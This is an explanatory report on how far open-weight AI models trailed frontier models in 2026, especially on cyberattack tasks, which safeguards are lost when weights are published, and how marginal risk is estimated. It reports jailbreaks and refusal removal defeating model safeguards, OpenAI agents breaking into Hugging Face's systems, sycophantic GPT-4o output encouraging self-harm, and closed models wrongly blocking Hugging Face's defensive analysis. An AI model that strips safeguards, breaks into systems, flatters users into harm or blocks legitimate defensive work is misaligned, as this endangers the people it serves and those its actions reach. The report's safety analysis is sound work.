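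CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every 400 points of additional ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. This method gives a model more credit for solving hard tasks and lets CAISI place models on one scale even if they were not all given the same tests.

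### The measurements of 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that, by its broadest measure, the best open-weight models had trailed the leading ones by an average of four months since January. In a separate result it published in October on cyber skills (attacking and defending computers), the best open model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of the lag on cyber tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It reports two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rates 18 as within reach of a technical person with little security knowledge, and eight as needing ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did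 about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

AISI's other test is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model has to plan and carry out the attack's 32 steps by itself, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few such simulations, and because a model may stall either from lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. Together the two tests give the range of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

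CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. That is a lag of about six months overall and about four months in cyber. CAISI's May evaluation (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Mozilla's figure, which Tom's Hardware reports, uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

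| Tester | Published in 2026 | What the tests measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Overall ability, average of the best open models | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
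| Mozilla | September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Whether the lag is shrinking is less clear. AISI's figures fell, and Cloutier and colleagues calculate that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current generation. But this trend rests on only three generations, and Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. One strong release can move any of these figures by months.

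AISI also compared costs at developers' advertised prices. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. The Opus models were expensive flagships, however. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more. Open-weight models are thus cheaper than the best closed models, but not always cheaper than closed models of equal ability.

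### Kimi K3 in the British and American tests

Moonshot's own results made K3 look almost level with the best American models in July 2026. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of K3's cyber skills that showed a much wider gap.

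According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, or working attack, and earns credit for the milestones it reaches on the way. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's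 machine, while the top American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Even with only one complete run, the institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network. If K3 succeeds once in ten tries on average, ten tries give about a 65% chance of at least one success. That estimate is generous, because one success is weak evidence for the true rate and the simulated network has no defenders. On a real network, the first few failures might set off an alarm.

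The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also tested the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from those models.

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, appears to have closed much of this gap. It scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the American average in July, according to results from Moonshot's November release that IT之家 reproduces. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. On a harder test, ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7% and GPT-6 Astra 42.4%. The jump from 32% to 74.7% probably overstates the improvement, because Moonshot's set-up may differ from the governments' and a developer can prepare a model for a public test.

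### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading models depend heavily on the tests used, even though the model's weights were the same each time. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, 2.2 months behind on the public index used in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, five months behind on AISI's 70 tasks, and eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

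Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks and can train on similar ones, sometimes without meaning to. CAISI therefore built a private test called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a well-known public programming test and 36 points behind on PortBench. The gap may be larger on PortBench because the test is harder. Easy tests hide differences because all the good models score near the top, as they do on CAISI's mathematics problems. But an analysis of 17 benchmarks also found that open models were further behind on private benchmarks (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Chinese models' scores on private benchmarks may be too low, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through other hosting firms, and a badly configured copy scores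 worse than it should.

Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The effort to do so, called elicitation, includes choosing the model's instructions, software tools and amount of computing. When CAISI left out an instruction that Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5% to 10%. AISI did no special tuning for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Weak elicitation matters more with open weights than with closed ones, since a determined user can keep improving the set-up for as long as a copy of the weights exists.

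All these measurements understate the lag because they count from a closed model's release, when the company has already had it for some time. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out in December and matched Fable 5, which had been released 175 days earlier. If Anthropic did have a model that capable in February, Ergo was more than nine months behind it.

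The date a model finished training is better for comparing companies, but its release date is more relevant to misuse by the public, because a criminal can't use a model that nobody outside the company can access.

### What a lag of a few months means

To convert a lag in months into a difference in ability, one must know how fast the leading models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates this for cyber tasks. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

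If open models follow the same path some months later, the leaders' tasks are longer by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If open models lag the best closed model by 4 months, the length of task they can do is 0.85 of a doubling behind, a factor of 1.8. A 7-month lag is about one and a half doublings, a factor of 2.8. So when the best closed model can reliably do a task that takes an expert an hour, open models can reliably do tasks that take an expert about 21 to 33 minutes.

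The inputs are rough. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and its estimated doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so the upper factor ranges from 2.6 to 3.3. Two closed models from April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted, so the real difference was probably larger for a while.

By the same formula, the lag can shrink without the gap shrinking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the doubling time was eight months. With the lag of 6 to 10 months it had measured for that year's open models, this gives a gap of a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. By mid-2026 the lag was shorter but progress was faster, and the factor was no smaller. This comparison is only approximate because the two doubling times cover overlapping periods, but it suggests that open models were keeping pace with the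 leaders more than overtaking them.

CAISI's scores for general ability lead to a similar conclusion. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The gap hardly matters for drafting a fraudulent email, since both models can do it. But the weaker model is far more likely to fail in a long attack where every step has to work.

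### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before everyone can get models with similar skills and without the same safeguards. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. A lag of 4 to 7 months from April 2026 would put the end of that preparation time between August and November. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same gains, but if Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro are roughly right, open models had made at least part of those gains by November.

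The delay before open models catch up helps only defenders who can act during it. Many organisations have no access to the most capable closed models, which their developers sometimes restrict to selected users. Those with access may find flaws faster than they can repair them, and a repair protects users only once they install it. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, defenders have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, however far open models lag behind the leading ones.

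Open models also help defenders, including those who can't get the best closed ones. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

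## Which safeguards are lost when models multiply

An open model that catches up with a closed one usually matches its skills but not the protections that the closed model's developer runs alongside it. A new chatbot's protection depends largely on whether each safeguard is in the model's weights or on the developer's servers.

### In the weights or on the server

Before someone can ask a hosted chatbot for help with something harmful, the company may require them to open an account and, for some of the most capable models, prove who they are. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, credit that programme with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

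The request then passes through an input filter, usually a separate program that estimates whether the text is harmful. If the filter lets it through, the chatbot may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The company's software may also label the answer, for instance by choosing words in a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise.

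The company can also keep records and search them for misuse that no single request would reveal. It can close an account, change the filters, retrain the model or take it offline. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are in the weights. The table shows what remains of each, assuming people run the open-weight and derivative models on their own machines.

| Safeguard | Hosted rival | Open-weight model | Derivative model |
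|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals (in the weights) | As strict as the rival makes them | Present until someone alters the weights | Often weaker, sometimes gone |
| Input and output filters | If the rival runs them | Only if the user adds them | Only if the user adds them |
| Monitoring | If the rival does it | None by the developer | None by the developer |
| Identity checks | If the rival requires them | None | None |
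| Closing accounts | On the rival's service only | No account to close | No account to close |
| Updates | Can reach all users at once | Old copies remain | Old copies remain |
| Withdrawal | Possible | Existing copies remain | Existing copies remain |
| Labelling of outputs | If the rival adds it | Usually optional | Usually optional |

A hosting firm that rents out an open model could put back most of what is missing, but only for its own customers.

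Tests on biology suggest that providers' filters produce many of the refusals that seem to come from the model itself. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents life-science tasks and recorded whether the provider's filter blocked each request or the model declined it. The filter accounted for more refusals than the model in most of the combinations of model and software tested. *RefusalBench* (2026) found a spread of 94.5 percentage points in refusal rates on identical biology prompts. It attributes the spread mainly to the way Anthropic serves its models, not to their weights, because nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. If Anthropic published those weights, copies run by others would probably lack much of the caution that Anthropic's customers see.

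Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and limited access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Once the weights were public, anyone running a private copy could leave out the screening and monitoring, so that only the trained refusals remained.

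### Releases that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had the same fault, OpenAI could have replaced its own files with a corrected version, but not the copies that people already had.

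Taking down a model's files makes it harder to get, but this works least well against people who want the faulty version, since they have good reason to keep it and pass it on. Updates have the same weakness. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information and told Moonshot, but had not received a reply when CBS News reported the case. Even if Moonshot had released a fix promptly, it would have protected only the copies whose owners installed it.

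Developers of open models also learn less from misuse. Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer that can't see how people use its model has less evidence for designing the next model's safeguards.

Many open models come with a licence that forbids certain uses, but a licence helps only if somebody can detect a breach and enforce the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

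AISI counts permanence among the advantages of open weights, because a provider can't change or retire a model that others depend on. Anthropic's customers had no such assurance in June 2026, when the company switched off its newest models worldwide after the US government restricted them. A hospital or research group may reasonably prefer a model that nobody can take away, but that permanence also means nobody can take the model away from a criminal.

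### Deliberate and accidental loss of refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers managed to tamper with all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. Many users don't need the skill to do this themselves, since others have already made thousands of derivative text models specifically altered to disable safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues.

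Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. Suppose an accounting firm fine-tunes an open model on several thousand tax questions. The same weights produce the tax answers and the refusals, so a change that improves one can damage the other, and nothing in this training checks whether the model still refuses what it used to. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training this way, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

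The firm will test its model on tax law and has little reason to ask it about explosives. If it publishes the model, the next developer may assume that the original refusals are intact and build on it. By then the model may have passed through several developers in several countries. Casper and colleagues point out that such chains make it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. The chains also let any one contributor introduce a hidden fault.

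Closed models also have this problem when companies let customers fine-tune them through an API. Several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite demonstrated it on such services. But the company still holds the altered model, so it can test the model before the customer uses it, keep filters around it and shut it down.

People who run a model have reason to keep the safeguards that protect them. In CAISI's tests, none of the publicly available attacks tricked GLM-5.2 into obeying hostile instructions hidden in an email or document. A thief who runs GLM-5.2 wants that protection as much as a bank does. But trained refusals mostly protect other people, and the thief gains by removing them.

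### GLM-5.2 beside Claude Opus 4.7

In 2026, the safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyberattacks and dual-use biology, which has both medical and weapons uses. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2, only a few months behind in ability, refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

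CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with plainly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known browser flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

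Both sets of results could be right if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a user openly states a harmful purpose, and SaferAI's tasks may not have stated one. Such refusals stop some people but do little against a capable attacker whose requests look like ordinary security work. Defenders make the same requests, so training the model to refuse them all would also deny help to the people who repair the flaws.

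CAISI tested the American models with their companies' filters on and GLM-5.2 with no filters, because that is what users get when they sign up for a closed service or download GLM-5.2. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what people can get from each model, but less so of how carefully Z.ai trained GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which may be stricter. It also did not alter GLM-5.2's weights, so a determined user could get at least as much from the model as CAISI did.

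Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simulated attackers using simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. As a competitor, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and it chose the attacks, so the exact range deserves some caution. The result is broadly consistent with what SaferAI and CAISI found for GLM-5.2, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

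### Failures of closed safeguards

Closed services are far from secure. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI, a non-profit that also took part in the Waterloo study, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In January, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, 2026) reported that all the models tested were highly vulnerable to deliberate attempts to get around their safeguards. Closing accounts also offers limited protection, because a well-funded group can open many before a company stops it. Anthropic blamed three Chinese developers for roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

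A closed developer controls the servers its model runs on, so it can repair such a failure for all its users once it learns of it. This protects people only if the company looks for failures and acts on them. A careless company that keeps its weights secret may offer little more protection than an open release.

Strict safeguards also block people with legitimate reasons for asking. CBS News reported that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models during July's break-in because the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, had misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attempted attack and blocked it. A developer that tightens its filters to catch more attackers may also block more defenders.

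### Why the least protected service matters most

Much of this protection would be lost even if no company published weights, because each company closes accounts only on its own service, and a person refused or banned by one can try another.

Suppose ten companies offer capable chatbots and each refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time. If their decisions are independent, all ten refuse with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that at least one helps is therefore

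1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Any one service would help only 5% of the time, but someone who can try ten services is eight times as likely to get help, even if no company lowers its standards.

But the services' decisions are not independent. Developers train chatbots on similar text, with similar methods and sometimes on one another's answers, so a request that one chatbot refuses as harmful will often be refused by the others. A jailbreak that works on one may also work on several. With ten services that each refuse 95% of the time, the chance of getting help from at least one is between 5%, if all ten always make the same decision, and 50%, if no two ever fail on the same request. Similar training probably pulls it below the 40% expected if the decisions were independent.

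Assuming that every service is equally strict is a more serious error in the opposite direction. Suppose nine services refuse 99% of the time and the tenth refuses only 59% of the time, so the average is still 95%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one helps rises to 46%, and the weakest service alone has a 41% chance of helping. If the nine strict services refused every time, the overall chance would fall only to 41%. If the weakest service instead matched the other nine, it would fall to just under 10%.

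Refusal rates vary even more among real models. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on high-risk biology prompts that a model ought to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 5.6%. Someone with access to that DeepSeek model could therefore avoid a refusal on about 94% of the prompts, even if Claude refused them. Even a careful company can have models that refuse far less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused 41.1%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. Anthropic had concentrated its strongest protections on its most capable models.

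A determined user will look for the laxest service, and word of it spreads. Open-weight models make this worse because the laxest option may be a modified version that refuses nothing and that its user can keep indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Strict services still prevent some harm. A refusal may stop someone who is acting on impulse or can't be bothered to open another account, and a company that notices a serious attempt can report it to the police. A model that answers may also not be useful, and BioTIER's refusal scores don't measure the quality of the answers. The risk of misuse depends most on the least protected service that can do the job, so strict safeguards on the best closed models matter most for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet.

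## Why the added risk is hard to estimate before release

Because a developer can't recall published weights, it has to estimate the harm they might do before it releases them. The usual approach compares the world with the release and the world without it. The difference is called marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure for open-weight models. They thought much of the disagreement over such models came from differing assumptions. An open model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, for example, but so can the internet. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by how much risk a release adds.

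The procedure has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes how much of this harm already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make things worse, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states their own assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

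They also applied the procedure to two threats. For pornographic fakes of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but open image models let people without skill make them of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone, and defences were hard to imagine. For automated searches for software flaws, they found a low marginal risk, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. Here they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not favour attackers. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, which suggests that this assumption, reasonable in 2024, has become doubtful.

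### Attempts, successes and losses

Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try a certain fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. A new model then raises the success rate to 3% and makes the fraud easier, so 1,500 people try it. The expected harm rises to $450,000, so the marginal risk is $250,000 a year.

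A laboratory test could at best have measured the change in the success rate. An estimate based on that change, with the number of attempts left at 1,000, would have put the increase in harm at $100,000, less than half the true figure. Defences matter just as much, and no test of the model can show how banks will respond to the new wave of fraud. If they cut the success rate to 1%, the harm would fall to $150,000, and the release would have left people slightly better off.

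The added risk of rare disasters is even harder to estimate. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. That adds 10 expected deaths a year. If the new chance is instead 20 in 100,000, the release adds 190. Fifty years without an attack would be almost equally likely in either case, so nobody could learn from experience which estimate was right. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives this lack of evidence as a reason why marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Evaluators can at least compare two models on the same test without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

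### Who the attackers are

The number of misuse attempts and their chance of success depend on who makes them, and developers are often vague about who that might be. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve leading developers. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind wrote of "low to medium resourced actors", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia gave no description. Most of the twelve keep their best models closed. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, which have the least control over who uses their models, had largely published nothing on the subject.

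A test's result depends on the kind of attacker it assumes. AISI gave each model five attempts at its cyber tasks, which may be a suitable limit for an intruder who has to avoid setting off alarms. Someone searching downloaded software for flaws could make hundreds of attempts without anyone noticing. Zhang proposes that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

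Estimating the risk of an open release requires considering more than one kind of user. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, each able to do more with the weights than the last: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to the model's own developer. Because the more skilled groups publish altered versions that anyone can download, a model's developer who considers only what novices could do with the original files will underestimate the capabilities available to them.

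Even perfect profiles of the people who might misuse a model would not show how many of them there are. The makers of open models have to rely on indirect signs, such as misuse of similar hosted services or altered versions that people post publicly, and these miss criminals who keep their altered copies private.

### What the model adds to existing tools

Zhang describes a trial, published in March 2026, in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices biosecurity questions. Some could use several leading AI models, while others had only internet search. The group with AI was about four times as accurate. Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, had found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. The tasks differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the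 models had also improved a great deal between the studies.

The trial is good evidence that AI helps novices answer such questions, but much weaker evidence about the marginal risk of any particular release. Making a weapon takes much more than answering questions correctly, and Kapoor and colleagues note that information may not be the main obstacle. The control group also had no AI, whereas a developer about to publish another open model would need to compare people who have the new model with people who have the open models already available. That difference might be close to zero.

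Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, as an example, that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, such as deaths or dollars.

### Versions and tools that nobody has tested

A company that hosts a chatbot can test nearly the same system its customers will use, but an open-weight developer has to consider the many versions other people might make, most of which don't exist yet. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, which involve questioning a model and examining its answers, show only a minimum for its worst behaviour. They also cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more in larger models. A high refusal rate at release is therefore less informative for larger models, even though it matters more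 for them.

The risk also depends on tools, documents and other models that may appear only after the release. A model that cannot finish a long task alone may manage it inside software that tracks its progress and divides the work. If a developer removes dangerous information from the training data, a user can still supply documents that contain it. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that two models with different strengths can be more useful for causing harm together than either is alone.

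Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a model's training, structure, tools or release method changes substantially. This is practical for a developer preparing its own next version, but after an open release, the makers of thousands of derivative models would have to do the testing. Casper and colleagues add that it is hard even to find out how far an open model has spread and what people use it for, so a developer may not know which derivatives matter most.

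### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it altered copies of the larger model to try to make them as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier open-weight developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could turn it into. OpenAI instead assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

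The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. This comparison helps assess whether gpt-oss could be dangerous in itself. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but only for biology, which helps assess how much risk its release would add.

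In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, where it was one point ahead. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. The altered version was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests some existing open model came close to the unaltered gpt-oss. On cyberattack tests it never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not substantially advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

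The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate because it estimates what a capable attacker could get from the model. The estimate's accuracy depends on how hard OpenAI tried. The researchers acknowledge that their training material was limited and their supporting software simple, so a real attacker might do better, and gpt-oss may be less safe than the study suggests. But they also did not alter the rival open models in the same way, which makes those models look weaker than they are and exaggerates the risk gpt-oss adds to what they already pose.

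How useful a model is to an attacker also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group working on its own machines but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

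The study could not forecast how many people would attempt an attack, how defenders would respond, or what later tools would add. It also treated test scores as the only thing that matters, although a model that is cheap to run or easy to adapt may do more harm than a slightly more capable one. Its findings also go out of date quickly. No model in OpenAI's study could finish a simulated network attack unaided, but eleven months later the open-weight Kimi K3 finished one in a British and American test. The simulations were different, but the comparison suggests that "well below expert level" may not remain true of open models for long.

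David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Montreal institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who reports this, gives the example that in the same month, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Krueger's objection also applies to the gpt-oss study, since a low score after a serious effort shows only that that effort failed.

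Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a different criticism, that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a changing baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight of the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. They could have cited gpt-oss as evidence that their models added little risk.

### How small increases add up

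The numbers below are invented. Risk starts at 100, and each of ten releases raises it by 10% of its level just before that release.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Points added | Level after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10 | 110 |
| Fifth | 10% | 15 | 161 |
| Tenth | 10% | 24 | 259 |

If ten developers release chatbots one after another, and each raises the risk of misuse by 10% over the level just before its release, the risk ends up at 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original level. Each developer can still truthfully say that it raised the risk by only a tenth. If they had all measured against the original level and agreed not to go more than 50% above it, the fifth release would have broken the limit.

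Developers could also stay under a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If each of the ten splits its release into two equal ones, every step adds just under 5%, and after twenty steps the risk is again 2.6 times the original. A rule against increases above 5% would block all ten larger releases but allow all twenty smaller ones. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and adds that the number of developers matters as much as the size of their steps. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

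Such warnings also come from people who do not oppose open release. Wallace and colleagues wrote that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump, and that developers should therefore consider total risk as well as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues say much the same. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies were inconsistent about whether to compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the lack of a shared baseline could let risk rise undetected across the industry.

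The invented example exaggerates in one respect, because it assumes that every release adds something new. If ten models all help with the same attack to the same degree, the first may account for nearly all the added risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post made this point with an extreme case in which each developer has an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI, and the first to do so has a 90% chance of causing human extinction. With two developers, the chance of extinction is 86.4%. With three it is 89.3%, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The post's simple arithmetic ignored such overlap, which is acknowledged in a footnote. But the commenter's example also illustrates the original complaint, because the third developer adds very little risk to a total that nobody would accept.

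Companies still have serious commercial and safety reasons for using a moving baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a fixed standard is clear and consistent but could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Refusing to publish a model may also protect nobody if an equally capable one without safeguards is already available.

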